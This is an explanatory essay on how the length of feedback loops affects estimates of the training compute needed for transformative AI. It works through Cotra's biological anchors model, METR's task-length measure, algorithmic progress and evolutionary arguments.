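# How long a feedback loop does transformative work need? Science, management and AI research

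## What is a feedback horizon, and why does it matter for forecasting AI?

A feedback horizon is the stretch of time or experience between an action and the information that shows whether it was a good one. It is a few seconds for a cook tasting soup and several years for someone planting an orchard. Feedback horizons matter for AI because AI systems need a great deal of feedback to learn. If each piece of feedback requires years of experience, training may take far more computing power than it does when feedback arrives with every word. Anyone estimating when AI could transform the economy therefore has to guess how long a feedback horizon the transformative work needs.

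### Training, FLOP and transformative AI

A modern AI model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, often many billions of them. Training searches for good values for these parameters. The model produces an output, a scoring rule assigns it a score, and an algorithm called stochastic gradient descent estimates which small change to each parameter would have raised the score and makes that change. This cycle repeats an enormous number of times. For a language model, the score depends on how well it predicted the next word in a text. In reinforcement learning, the model takes a series of actions and receives a reward, sometimes only at the end. One complete attempt, from the start to the scored outcome, is called an episode.

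Researchers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. In the simplest networks, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition every time the model produces an output. The total computation therefore grows with the size of the model and the amount of experience it processes, and the feedback horizon affects the latter. Forecasters usually compare these totals in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, because they are so large.

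The grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy wanted to know when such totals might become affordable for transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with an effect on the scale of the industrial revolution. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated the size of such a model by comparison with the human brain, and then the FLOP needed to train it. Cotra defined the effect as a tenfold increase in the rate of economic growth, and told the podcast host Daniel Filan that the economy would then double every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. A model might do this by taking over a wide range of jobs, or by speeding up research so much that some other technology does it. The biggest uncertainty for this kind of model was a quantity called effective horizon length. Cotra thought anything from one second to several years plausible, and changing this value alone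 across that range moves the central estimate from about 10<sup>31</sup> to about 10<sup>38</sup> FLOP.

### Effective horizon length

Effective horizon length is the average amount of experience a model must process before it becomes clear, at a chosen level of confidence, whether a small change to the model helped or hurt. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* reproduces Cotra's original wording, which lists delayed consequences as one of several things that can lengthen the horizon. Consequences may also depend heavily on chance, the true measure of success may be available only rarely, with noisy or biased stand-ins the rest of the time, or the most important cases may hardly ever come up.

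The unit is the subjective second, the amount of work or experience a model gets through that would take a person one second. People read roughly three or four words a second, so a language model's subjective second is the time it takes to process that many, according to CeSIA, a French AI safety centre. On fast hardware, that may be a tiny fraction of a second of clock time.

Next-word prediction has a short feedback horizon. The text already contains the answer, so the model gets a score after every word, a fraction of a subjective second after the previous one. A slightly better model will still predict some words worse than its predecessor did, but it predicts thousands of words so quickly that the improvement soon shows.

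Suppose a model runs a company for five years, and its only feedback is learning at the end whether the company succeeded. At 2,000 working hours a year, it waits 10,000 hours, or 36 million subjective seconds, for that feedback. Epoch's *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* compares running a company with balancing a pole on one's hand, where feedback takes less than a second, and puts the gap between their horizons at up to eight orders of magnitude.

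That figure is an upper bound on a loosely defined quantity. Founders hear from customers every week, and a model could learn a good part of the job from such signals. This has happened on a small scale in the video game Dota. A match takes about 20 minutes, but Cotra notes that OpenAI's system became very strong with a horizon of only about two minutes, largely because its skill in fast combat made up for mediocre strategy over the whole match.

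Cotra also offers a toy calculation of how such averaging might work. A simulated creature must learn to control a complicated body, with feedback at every step, and to walk in the right direction, with a reward only after 10,000 steps. If *N* parts of the learning go into movement and *M* parts into direction, the effective horizon might be something like (*N* × 1 + *M* × 10,000)/(*N* + *M*). If *N* is 99 and *M* is 1, that comes to about 101 steps. Cotra says it is unclear whether real training runs divide up so neatly, because nobody knows how to measure what share of a network goes to each skill.

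### Four lengths that are easy to confuse

Suppose a manager at a software company has to set the price of a subscription. The invented numbers below show how much four different "lengths" of this task can differ.

| Length | What it measures | The pricing decision |
|---|---|---|
| Task length | How long the work takes a person | An afternoon |
| Outcome delay | How long the world takes to show the result | A year, until customers renew or leave |
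| Turnaround time | How long one experiment takes, from the decision to run it until the result | Two weeks, for a trial price shown to some visitors |
| Effective horizon length | How much experience it takes to tell a slightly better price-setter from a slightly worse one | Perhaps hundreds of decisions, depending on how erratic renewals are |

None of these determines the others. An afternoon's work can have consequences for a decade, and a computer may need only minutes to check a proof that took a mathematician three years. The two-week trial is quick because it measures whether visitors buy, which is easier to find out than what the manager cares about. Much of the argument about short feedback depends on whether the answer to the easier question is a good guide to the answer to the harder one.

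### Waiting is not computing

The most important distinction is between outcome delay and effective horizon length, because they have different effects on how much computation is needed. A model might act for an hour and then wait a year for the outcome. At Cotra's central guess of 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per subjective second, the hour of work takes 3.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. A model that had to think and act through the entire year would use about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, nearly nine thousand times as much. Waiting uses almost no computation, since the chips can do something else in the meantime.

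Waiting for outcomes can add a great deal of calendar time, because training goes in rounds and each round starts from the model that the last one improved. Cotra gave Filan the example of a run with 100 million data points, where it often works best to process 100,000 of them in parallel at each step and take only 1,000 sequential steps. If every step had to wait a year for its outcomes, the run would last a thousand years, though the waiting would not require many more FLOP.

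A task can also require enormous computation but only a short wait for feedback. Cotra imagines a model spending a few subjective years on a theorem or a novel, perhaps a few hours by the clock, before a person judges the result. This is possible only where the model can work without waiting for events in the world, as it can in a proof or a simulation. Faster chips do not shorten the wait to learn whether customers will renew their subscriptions.

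A forecast based only on computation will therefore be too pessimistic if it counts a year of waiting for feedback as a year of computation, and too optimistic if it leaves out the waiting time. Cotra's forecast of dates depends mainly on when the computation becomes affordable, and Cotra told Filan that shortages of data and training environments could make the actual date later.

The hour-and-a-year example also depends on being able to trace the outcome back to that hour. A chief executive makes hundreds of further decisions before the annual results come in. The results reflect all of those decisions, so the model would have to process much of that year to work out which ones mattered.

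### METR's time horizon measures something else

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a widely quoted figure called the "time horizon", a name that can be confusing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an AI agent is expected to complete with a given probability, often 50%. It belongs in the first row of the table. METR (2026) warns against reading it as the time a model can work on its own. It is the amount of human labour the model can replace with a 50% success rate, and models usually finish much faster than people do.

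*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can complete tasks that take a person about one working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The article is an account of the November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

These models could have trained on week-long tasks without waiting a week for feedback, because a program that takes an engineer a week to write may pass or fail its tests in minutes. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, credits reinforcement learning with the gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check solutions automatically. The same training is harder to apply where success is ill-defined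 or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new direction for research. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. A rising time horizon is good evidence that models can handle longer tasks of the kind METR sets, but much weaker evidence about whether they can learn from slow outcomes.

### Noise, and why it multiplies the cost of delay

Good decisions sometimes turn out badly and poor ones well, so a single outcome rarely settles anything. Elementary statistics shows how many are enough. Suppose two versions of a model each make *n* attempts, and the outcomes within each group scatter with standard deviation *s*. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of *s*√(2/*n*). To hold false alarms to 5% and still catch a real improvement of size *d* 80% of the time, *d* has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the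 5%, plus 0.84 for the 80%). Solving for *n* gives

*n* ≈ 2 × 2.8² × (*s*/*d*)² ≈ 16(*s*/*d*)²

attempts in each group. An improvement as large as the noise takes 16 attempts a side, and one a tenth as large takes 1,600.

For next-word prediction, a comparison with 1,600 attempts on each side takes 3,200 words, or about a quarter of an hour's reading. With the same ratio of noise to improvement, a comparison of companies that each take five years needs 3,200 companies and 16,000 company-years. The total time is greater by a factor of about a hundred million because each attempt is that much longer.

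Slow and noisy feedback multiply each other's effects. The total experience needed is the number of attempts times the length of each, and the number of attempts grows with the square of the noise. Doubling the noise quadruples the total, and doubling the length of each attempt as well raises it eightfold. A slow loop with a clear outcome can be tolerable, since 16 companies in each group might be enough, and so can a noisy loop that takes only a second.

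The rule covers a single comparison. Gradient descent uses samples more efficiently, because one batch of experience yields an estimate for every parameter at once, but noise increases the number of samples it needs in a similar way. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) point out in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* that if the variance of that estimate rises by some factor, multiplying the batch size, and so the number of samples, by the same factor exactly offsets the increase.

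Extra hardware helps with noise more than with delay. Cotra explained the difference to Filan with two examples. An image classifier that gets feedback on only half its answers needs more images, but it can process them in parallel because no answer depends on the one before. Making a pot of coffee has a clear result, but only after a series of steps that must happen in order. Rewarding each correct step would shorten that loop, but these intermediate rewards are proxy measures and can be biased. The sample-size rule doesn't protect against bias, because more attempts make the answer more precise without making it correct.

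### The dispute over units

One reader of Cotra's draft objected that the definition is inconsistent. The phrase "how much data" suggests an amount of information, but the stated unit is a second, and the formula for training computation seems to use the same quantity as seconds per data point. The reader also considered it a leap of faith to convert data into seconds by asking how long a brain would need to process them.

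The objection is only partly right. At a fixed rate, such as three or four words per second, an amount of text can be converted directly into a number of subjective seconds. The choice of rate does not affect the total computation, provided the FLOP per subjective second assume the same rate, because a faster rate means more computation in each second and proportionally fewer seconds. The objection does hold where Cotra takes the FLOP per second from the brain and the seconds from a guess about human life or work, because the estimate then assumes that a model's second is worth about as much as a person's.

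What counts as one data point is less clear. The definition includes noise if read literally, since erratic outcomes take more experience to judge. But when Filan asked about noise, Cotra treated it separately, as already reflected in the past training runs behind the estimate. She described the horizon as how long a model does things in series before it gets feedback on whether it has succeeded. This narrower reading fits the formula better, because the formula has a separate term for the number of data points, and including noise in the horizon as well would count it twice.

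Some experimental evidence also supports treating the horizon as a multiplier on data, whatever the unit. Hilton and colleagues trained networks to label handwritten digits, with a reward straight after each guess, but made the learning algorithm credit each reward to earlier guesses as well, over a horizon they varied from 1 to 256 steps. Their theory splits the noise in the gradient into a part that comes from the task and a part that comes from misplaced credit and grows with the horizon. As the theory predicts, the number of guesses needed to reach 99% accuracy closely followed a straight line as the horizon grew, rising from a fixed starting amount, though the fit was worse for short horizons and larger networks. At long horizons, doubling the horizon therefore roughly doubles the data needed. Hilton and colleagues say this validates and refines Cotra's analysis, but they used a toy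 setting in which each digit was independent of the last and the model never had to explore to find a reward.

Measurement looks like the more serious difficulty. Epoch's post tentatively concludes that horizon length cannot in practice be used to estimate the computation that transformative AI would need. Measuring it for a real job takes careful experiments, and even world-class teams have probably got such experiments wrong. Reasoning from the apparent length of the feedback loops is easier, but it probably overstates the computation needed, since someone learning to run a company gets much of the relevant feedback in far less than months or years.

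## How far does the assumed horizon move the compute estimate?

However hard the horizon is to measure, a forecast of training computation needs some value for it. Cotra estimates the FLOP needed to train a transformative model with the formula

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*<sup>α</sup>

where

- *F* is the computation the model does in each subjective second. The central value is 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, ten times the central estimate for the human brain.
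- *H* is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds.
- *P* is the number of parameters. It follows from *F* on the assumption that a model does about 30 FLOP per parameter per subjective second, which gives about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup>, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.
- *K* and α are constants that convert the number of parameters into the number of data points needed for training. They come from theory and from past training runs, and a worked example has *K* = 1,700 and α = 0.8.

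Each data point is one horizon's worth of experience, which lasts *H* subjective seconds and takes *F* FLOP per subjective second. With these values, *K* × *P*<sup>α</sup> is about 6.5 × 10<sup>14</sup> data points, or roughly two per parameter, so the total is about 6.5 × 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP for each second of horizon. A year-long horizon would require about 650 trillion subjective years of experience, whereas GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was trained on the equivalent of about 3,000 years of reading.

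Model size affects the total more steeply than the horizon does. Making the horizon ten times as long multiplies the total by ten, while giving the model ten times as many parameters multiplies it by about 63, because the larger model needs about ten times the computation in each second and 10<sup>0.8</sup> (about 6.3) times as many data points.

### Short, medium and long horizons

Cotra divides the possible horizons, from one second to 32 years, into three ranges, each spanning three orders of magnitude. Within a range, Cotra treats every order of magnitude as equally likely. Each range also has a weight, which is the probability that it leads to a roughly correct estimate of the least computation needed to train a transformative model with 2020 methods.

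| Range | Horizon | Median horizon | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 to 1,000 seconds | 32 seconds | 10<sup>31</sup> | 20% |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | About 1 year | 10<sup>38</sup> | 15% |

The original text gives 8.8 hours as the lower end of the long range, but this looks like a mistake. If the ranges have equal spans, the long one starts at 10<sup>6</sup> seconds, or about 12 days. A range that started at 8.8 hours would have a median of about two months instead of a year.

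Answering customer service calls would fall in the short range. The horizon is at most the length of the whole call and probably much shorter, since a good reply mostly depends on what the customer has just said. Deciding whether to invest in a start-up might have a horizon of hours or days, if the investor treats each company as a separate case. For the long range, Cotra imagines a population of agents that compete and cooperate in a simulated world, with each episode lasting several subjective years. The main reason to take such horizons seriously is an argument from evolution. Cotra gives the medium range the most weight because shortcuts in training might plausibly shorten a horizon of months or years by two or three orders of magnitude, and less plausibly by five or six.

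The horizon accounts for slightly less of the spread in compute estimates than the table suggests. The median horizons span six orders of magnitude, while the median FLOP estimates span seven. Multiplying the central values gives 2 × 10<sup>32</sup>, 2 × 10<sup>35</sup> and 2 × 10<sup>38</sup> FLOP, a span of six orders of magnitude. Cotra instead combines probability distributions for all the terms, and the median of the result can differ from the product of the central values.

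The remaining 35% of the weight goes to estimates outside these ranges. One of them has 5% of the weight. It starts from the computation in a human brain between birth and age 32 and adds a margin for less efficient learning, which gives a median of about 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP. Another 10% goes to the computation in all animal brains over the course of evolution, about 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP, and 10% to the chance that even this would be too little.

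The last 10% goes to the "genome anchor", which combines a horizon of 1 to 32 years with only 7.5 × 10<sup>8</sup> parameters, the number of bytes in the human genome. Its median is 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> FLOP, a tenth of the medium range's. The estimate is lower despite the slow feedback because there are so few parameters to learn.

### A worked example: learning a new video game

People can learn to play an unfamiliar video game well in a few hours. In 2020 no AI system could do this, although some had mastered single games after thousands of subjective years of practice. Training a model to learn new games quickly is a form of meta-learning, in which a model becomes good at learning new skills by itself. Each data point is a complete attempt to learn a new game, which Cotra assumes lasts one subjective hour.

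The model in the example is larger than a bee's brain and smaller than a mouse's, with 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP per subjective second and 3 × 10<sup>9</sup> parameters. The formula gives

3,600 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 1,700 × (3 × 10<sup>9</sup>)<sup>0.8</sup> ≈ 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

The printed calculation uses 10<sup>11</sup> for the number of parameters, which would give 4 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The stated answer of 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> must therefore come from using 3 × 10<sup>9</sup> parameters instead.

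At the report's price of 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per dollar, this training run would have cost about $200 million. Training a model of the same size with feedback every second would have cost about $65,000. Cotra was not surprised that nobody had spent $200 million on a skill with so little commercial value. The example fits the formula, but it is a weak test because the method might have failed at any price.

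It is a better test of the genome anchor. If the amount of training depended on the size of a genome, which is about the same in mice and people, the model would need about 7.5 × 10<sup>8</sup> hour-long data points and 2.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. That would have cost less than $3 million. Researchers had already tried and failed to build models that could pick up complex skills within minutes, which Cotra counted as substantial evidence against the anchor.

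### When a job mixes fast and slow feedback

Most jobs combine skills with different horizons. A player of the strategy game StarCraft uses reflexes constantly, tactics several times a game, and an overall strategy only once a game. The effective horizon is some average over these skills, and that average depends on how much experience a model needs with the slower ones.

Some researchers Cotra had heard from expected that learning to predict what comes next would account for nearly all the training compute, because a model could apply the concepts it learned that way to slower skills with little extra training. Another view was that some fixed share of the data, such as 1% or 10%, has to come from slow tasks. Even a 1% share could largely determine the average horizon. If one data point in a hundred lasts a year and the rest last a second, the average is more than three and a half days.

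A third possibility is that a model needs fewer examples at each longer horizon. Suppose a share *q* of the data goes to one-second horizons, the same share of what remains goes to ten-second horizons, and so on up to 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, or 32 years, which also takes whatever is left at the end. The share at a horizon of 10<sup>*n*</sup> seconds is *q*(1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>, and the average is

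*H* = Σ *q*(1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup> × 10<sup>*n*</sup> + (1 − *q*)<sup>10</sup> × 10<sup>9</sup> seconds,

with *n* running from 0 to 9. Cotra worked this out for *q* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.8. The table adds two more values, and the training FLOP that follow from the central values of the other terms.

| *q* | Share of data at 32 years | Effective horizon | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% | 4.4 years | 9 × 10<sup>38</sup> |
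| 0.5 | 0.2% | 25 days | 1 × 10<sup>37</sup> |
| 0.8 | 1 in 2 million | 15 minutes | 6 × 10<sup>33</sup> |
| 0.9 | 1 in a billion | 9 seconds | 6 × 10<sup>31</sup> |

Each step up multiplies the horizon by ten and the share of data by 1 − *q*, so each step contributes 10(1 − *q*) times as much to the average horizon as the one before. When *q* is below 0.9, that factor is greater than one, and the slowest skills contribute the most. At *q* = 0.8, more than half of the 15-minute average comes from one data point in every two million.

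This makes it hard to estimate *H* by thinking about a job. Nobody can tell that way whether a manager-in-training needs one long episode per million short ones or one per thousand, yet the answer changes the compute estimate by orders of magnitude. Cotra was initially most sympathetic to the view that slow skills dominate, but ended up very uncertain. In Cotra's experience, differing intuitions on this point were an important source of disagreement about when transformative AI would arrive.

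### Is the cost really proportional to the horizon?

The formula makes the amount of experience strictly proportional to *H*. The straight line that Hilton and colleagues found with handwritten digits has a constant term as well:

experience needed = *A* + *B* × *h*

Here *h* is the horizon in steps, *A* is roughly what the task would take with immediate feedback, and *B* is how much each additional step of delay adds.

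The constant could matter a great deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *A* is 1,000 times *B*. Lengthening the horizon from one step to 100 then adds only about 10% to the experience needed. Lengthening it from one step to a million multiplies the experience needed by about 1,000, instead of the million the formula would have given. Three of the six orders of magnitude between the short and long medians would disappear. Hilton and colleagues point out that the horizon term must eventually dominate for any fixed task, but that it is unclear whether the constant is negligible for any realistic task.

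Their comparison of different tasks gives some idea of the size of the effect. For a model of a given size, compute-efficient training took about 2,000 times as much data on a one-against-one version of Dota as on a digit task with immediate rewards. Longer horizons are a plausible reason, but not the only one, since earlier research had found a 20-fold difference between predicting small images and predicting text, neither of which involves delayed rewards.

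The experiments by Hilton and colleagues also did not rule out that data needs grow in direct proportion to model size, which would make α equal to 1 instead of 0.8. If the formula still has to match models with 10<sup>11</sup> parameters, this change raises the estimate for a model with 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> parameters about fivefold. That is a significant correction, but choosing a horizon of months instead of seconds changes the estimate much more.

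### The GPT-N anchor

If the constant part dominates, training a transformative model might take little more computation than training a very large language model. In 2022 Cotra added a separate anchor for this possibility, called "GPT-N" after OpenAI's models. A pure language model has a horizon of about one subjective second, whereas the median of the short range is 32 seconds, so the new anchor lowered the low end of the estimate. With *H* = 1, the formula gives 6.5 × 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP.

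Under the anchor, developers could still follow next-word prediction with reinforcement learning on slower tasks, provided that the reinforcement learning took orders of magnitude less data. In the mixed model, *q* would then be very close to 1.

Cotra had not seen much evidence that models could learn slow skills with less compute than the 2020 estimate implied. The change came mainly from requiring less of the first transformative systems, since automating AI research might be enough. The GPT-N anchor therefore depends on claims about both which work matters and how models learn.

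### Did the horizon turn out not to matter?

The 2020 forecast put transformative AI at around 2050, and by 2022 Cotra had moved the date to about 2040. Even 2040 now looks late to many forecasters. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) argues that the error had little to do with the assumed horizons and came mainly from algorithmic progress (better methods that reach the same result with less computation).

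Cotra had expected such methods to improve efficiency by about 30% a year. The main source was a study of image classification, in which the computation needed to match a model from 2012 had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress on transformative tasks, because researchers cannot directly optimise for something that nobody has built. Efficiency actually improved about threefold a year, according to the figures Alexander uses. "Effective compute", the available computation multiplied by the gain in efficiency, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. In one recalculation, putting the measured growth rates into a later version of Cotra's model moved its median date from 2043 to 2030.

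Alexander says that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so keeping only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days would barely change the forecast. Cotra's weights support this. The anchors with lower medians than the medium range have weights of 5%, 20% and 10%, or 35% in total, and half of the medium range's 30% brings this to 50%. If the anchors did not overlap, the overall median would be the median of the medium range.

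This only shows that the weights were balanced. If the evidence had persuaded Cotra to move 15 percentage points of weight from the long range to the short one, the median would have dropped to the very bottom of the medium range. Critics of the essay have also replied that a guess isn't trustworthy just because it lies between two extreme ones. The evolution estimate, for example, assumes the average ancestor had about the computing power of a nematode worm. Anyone who thinks this has no bearing on AI has reason to doubt the method that produced the other numbers.

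Alexander also argues that the differences between horizons matter little when the total gap is about twelve orders of magnitude. At a constant growth rate of 3.6-fold a year, closing that gap takes about 22 years, and at 10.7-fold it takes about 12, so using the wrong growth rate produces an error of about ten years. Moving from the medium range to the short one removes 3.5 orders, which saves about six years at the slower rate and a little over three at the faster one. Alexander is right that the growth rate was the bigger mistake, but the seven orders between the short and long medians still take almost seven years at the faster rate and nearly thirteen at the slower.

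The weakest part of the essay is its use of METR's results. Alexander argues that they rule out the short range because models can already do most tasks that take people a few seconds. But METR measures the length of tasks, not of the feedback loops in training. The short range implied a total of around 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP with the methods of 2020. It didn't imply that models would transform the economy once they could do seconds-long tasks.

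Evidence also suggests that task length mostly reflects general capability. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale. They gave each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, chosen so that the gap between the two predicted the model's score. They fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of METR's task length, using about 60% of the models that had both figures, and checked it on the rest. Capability explained 85% of the variation. Larger models, better algorithms and more data can all raise general capability without requiring slower feedback.

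Some critics instead attribute the fast progress to developers letting models compute for much longer while they answer. The formula leaves this out because it covers only training. Alexander accepts that this made a difference around 2024, but considers it too small to explain much of an error this large.

### What six years of better algorithms do to the range

Cotra's totals assume the methods of 2020, so a comparison with today's models has to allow for algorithmic progress since then. Ho and colleagues estimate this progress at about sixfold a year, twice the rate in Alexander's essay. Over six years, a threefold annual gain reduces the computation needed by a factor of 729, and a sixfold gain by a factor of about 47,000.

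| Range | 2020 methods | After six years at 1.3× | After six years at 3× | After six years at 6× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10<sup>31</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> | 1 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Medium | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 6 × 10<sup>33</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>31</sup> | 6 × 10<sup>29</sup> |
| Long | 10<sup>38</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>37</sup> | 1 × 10<sup>35</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>33</sup> |

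Algorithmic progress lowers all three estimates by the same factor, so the short and long estimates still differ by seven orders of magnitude.

Developers usually keep their training compute secret, but Anthropic recently disclosed an upper limit for many of its models. According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, including some that were among the most capable in the world. On LessWrong, backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that this figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply notes that the very strongest models may have used more, since Kaplan says only "most".

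At the sixfold rate, the short estimate is therefore only about twice the limit that Kaplan gives, a negligible difference in a calculation this rough. The medium estimate is about 6,000 times the limit, and the long one about 20 million times. Compute should no longer be much of an obstacle to transformative AI if the short assumption is right, but under the long one, algorithmic gains at the same rate would still take more than nine years to bring the requirement down to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Larger training runs would shorten the wait.

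This comparison assumes that gains measured on existing benchmarks carry over to training with slow feedback. They might not, because developers have had far more practice at making next-word prediction efficient than at learning from outcomes that take months. But a better method of tracing outcomes back to decisions would shorten the effective horizon itself, and the long-horizon estimate would then fall faster than the short-horizon one.

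The comparison also assumes the brain-based model size. Total compute does not determine the horizon, because a small model with slow feedback can take as much computation as a large one with fast feedback. By Cotra's formula, 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP would train a model with 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> parameters at a horizon of about a second and a half, or a model with 10<sup>12</sup> parameters at a horizon of about 14 hours. If transformative work needs only the smaller model, horizons of many hours may already be feasible.

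Existing models provide some evidence about the short range. In 2020 Cotra reasoned that if a training run of about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP could produce a transformative model, some company would probably have done it already. The forecast therefore assigned no probability to totals below that level and reduced the probability of those up to 10<sup>27</sup>, which removed about a tenth of the short range's distribution. At the sixfold rate, 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today is equivalent to about 5 × 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP with 2020 methods, and nearly half of the short range's distribution lies below that. Economic growth has not risen tenfold, so someone who accepts the sixfold estimate should now give the short range less weight. The reduction should be much less than half, because companies need time to put new models to use and the newest ones are only weeks old. The same evidence barely affects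 the case for the long range, which would lose most of its credibility if models trained on 10<sup>26</sup> or 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP transformed the economy.

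## Why might transformative work need months or years of feedback?

The case for long horizons rests mainly on one ability, learning new things quickly. Cotra argued in 2020 that a transformative model would need this ability, and that training it might take feedback on the scale of an animal's lifetime. The argument has five steps:

1. A model can transform the economy on its own only if it can master skills and ideas that its training data did not contain.
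2. To do that, it has to learn about as efficiently as a person.
3. Stochastic gradient descent learns far less efficiently than people do. The ability itself therefore has to be trained, through meta-learning.
4. Animals owe their ability to learn to natural selection, over generations that lasted months or years.
5. It may take a similar amount of experience to tell which of two models learns better, so the default horizon is months or years.

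The inefficiency of gradient descent and the length of animal generations are empirical matters. The requirements of transformative work depend partly on how much a single model has to do alone. Cotra offered the analogy between animal generations and training episodes only as a "naive" default. The analogy uses the length of a generation from evolution, without assuming that training needs as much computation as evolution did.

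### Does the work require learning like a person's?

Cotra thinks a model that took over a wide range of jobs would have to learn each one as a new employee does. A model that transformed the economy by speeding up research would get ahead of human researchers, so it would have to explore new fields with little help.

Both cases assume that one model does the work by itself. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, expects a more gradual process in which many narrow systems spread through the economy and take on broader tasks as data from their use improves later versions. New skills could then arrive with the next version of a model, so the current one would not have to learn them on the job.

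A model may not need to learn as efficiently as a person if experience is easy to gather. A thousand copies can each spend an hour with an unfamiliar programming tool and contribute to the same training set. This doesn't help when experience is scarce. A company enters a particular market for the first time only once, and a thousand copies of the model would still have one result to learn from.

In 2022, Cotra thought that automating AI research might be enough. If so, models would also not need to learn efficiently at first. They could do work close to the examples in their training data and then help develop better learners.

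### Is ordinary training too inefficient?

People usually need a few years of practice to play StarCraft or Dota professionally. Cotra noted that AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft system, needed 400,000 subjective years, and OpenAI's Dota system needed 7,000. Cotra attributed the gap to people's ability to reason about what an experience means and change only the relevant part of their thinking, while gradient descent applies one general rule to every data point. Decades of use had not made gradient descent much more efficient, so Cotra doubted that researchers could design by hand an algorithm that learned as efficiently as people.

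The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a new StarCraft player has spent a childhood learning how objects move and what an enemy is, while AlphaStar started without that background. Language models, like people, start with broad knowledge, and they can pick up a pattern from a few examples in a prompt without any change to their parameters. This is already a form of meta-learning. It comes from next-word prediction, because predicting the rest of a document often requires working out from its beginning what kind of document it is.

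Cotra knew that GPT-3 could pick up patterns from examples in its prompt but gave this little weight, because a person would grasp the same patterns in less than a minute. For example, a model that continues a list of English sentences and their French translations already knows both languages, so it only has to recognize the pattern. The important question is whether this ability, a by-product of short-horizon training, extends to skills that take people hours or months to learn.

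### How much could one generation contribute?

Many animals can learn things their ancestors never encountered. Dogs, for instance, learn over several months to guide blind people or find explosives. Cotra infers that natural selection improved the brain's structure, attention, motivation and development over hundreds of millions of generations.

Theorists disagree about how much selection can achieve in one generation. In his 2007 essay *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines two parents with sixteen children, two of whom survive to reproduce. Selection keeps one child in eight, which is three halvings, or three bits of information. By this reasoning, selection adds at most a few bits per generation across all traits combined. But computer simulations did not support the argument, as Yudkowsky acknowledges in *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For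 Evolution (post summary)*.

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a much looser limit:

information gained per generation ≤ *k* × *N* × *C*

Information here measures how far selection has shifted the population's genetic make-up from what it would have been otherwise. *N* is the population size, and *k* is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. *C* measures, in bits, how unequally individuals reproduce. Under weak selection, it is roughly the variance in relative fitness divided by 2 ln 2. In a hypothetical population of 10,000 sexually reproducing animals with a relative-fitness variance of 0.1, *C* is about 0.07 and the limit is about 1,400 bits per generation.

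Earlier limits were stricter because they left out the role of chance. Very strong selection on a single gene variant gains only about one bit per unit of *C*, but weak selection can gain up to *N* bits. In one simulation by Hledík and colleagues, selection had little effect on any one of 1,000 sites in the genome. Each site held about 0.09 bits, but together they held 88 bits. Learning ability probably depends on many genes, so it could have built up in the same way.

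A generation can therefore yield many bits, but the limit covers every trait at once, from teeth to immune defences, and nobody knows how much of it goes to learning. The answer has only a limited effect on Cotra's argument, because more bits per generation would reduce the number of generations evolution needed but not the length of each one.

### Is a generation a lower or an upper bound?

A generation could be a much longer feedback loop than transformative work needs. Natural selection takes that long because it works only through reproduction. A mouse may learn a route to food in a day, but any genetic advantage behind that skill spreads only when the mouse has offspring. A researcher, however, can give a model a learning task and score the result within the hour.

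A generation could also be too short. Mastering a research field takes a person years, which is longer than many animals live, so a test the length of a mouse's life might miss the kind of learning that matters most. A single life is also a noisy test. Suppose better learning gives an animal 1% more surviving offspring on average, and luck makes the standard deviation as large as the average. By the sample-size rule for comparing two versions of a model, detecting the difference reliably would take about 160,000 animals in each group. Cotra's default of one generation therefore makes sense only on the narrower reading of the horizon, which leaves out noise.

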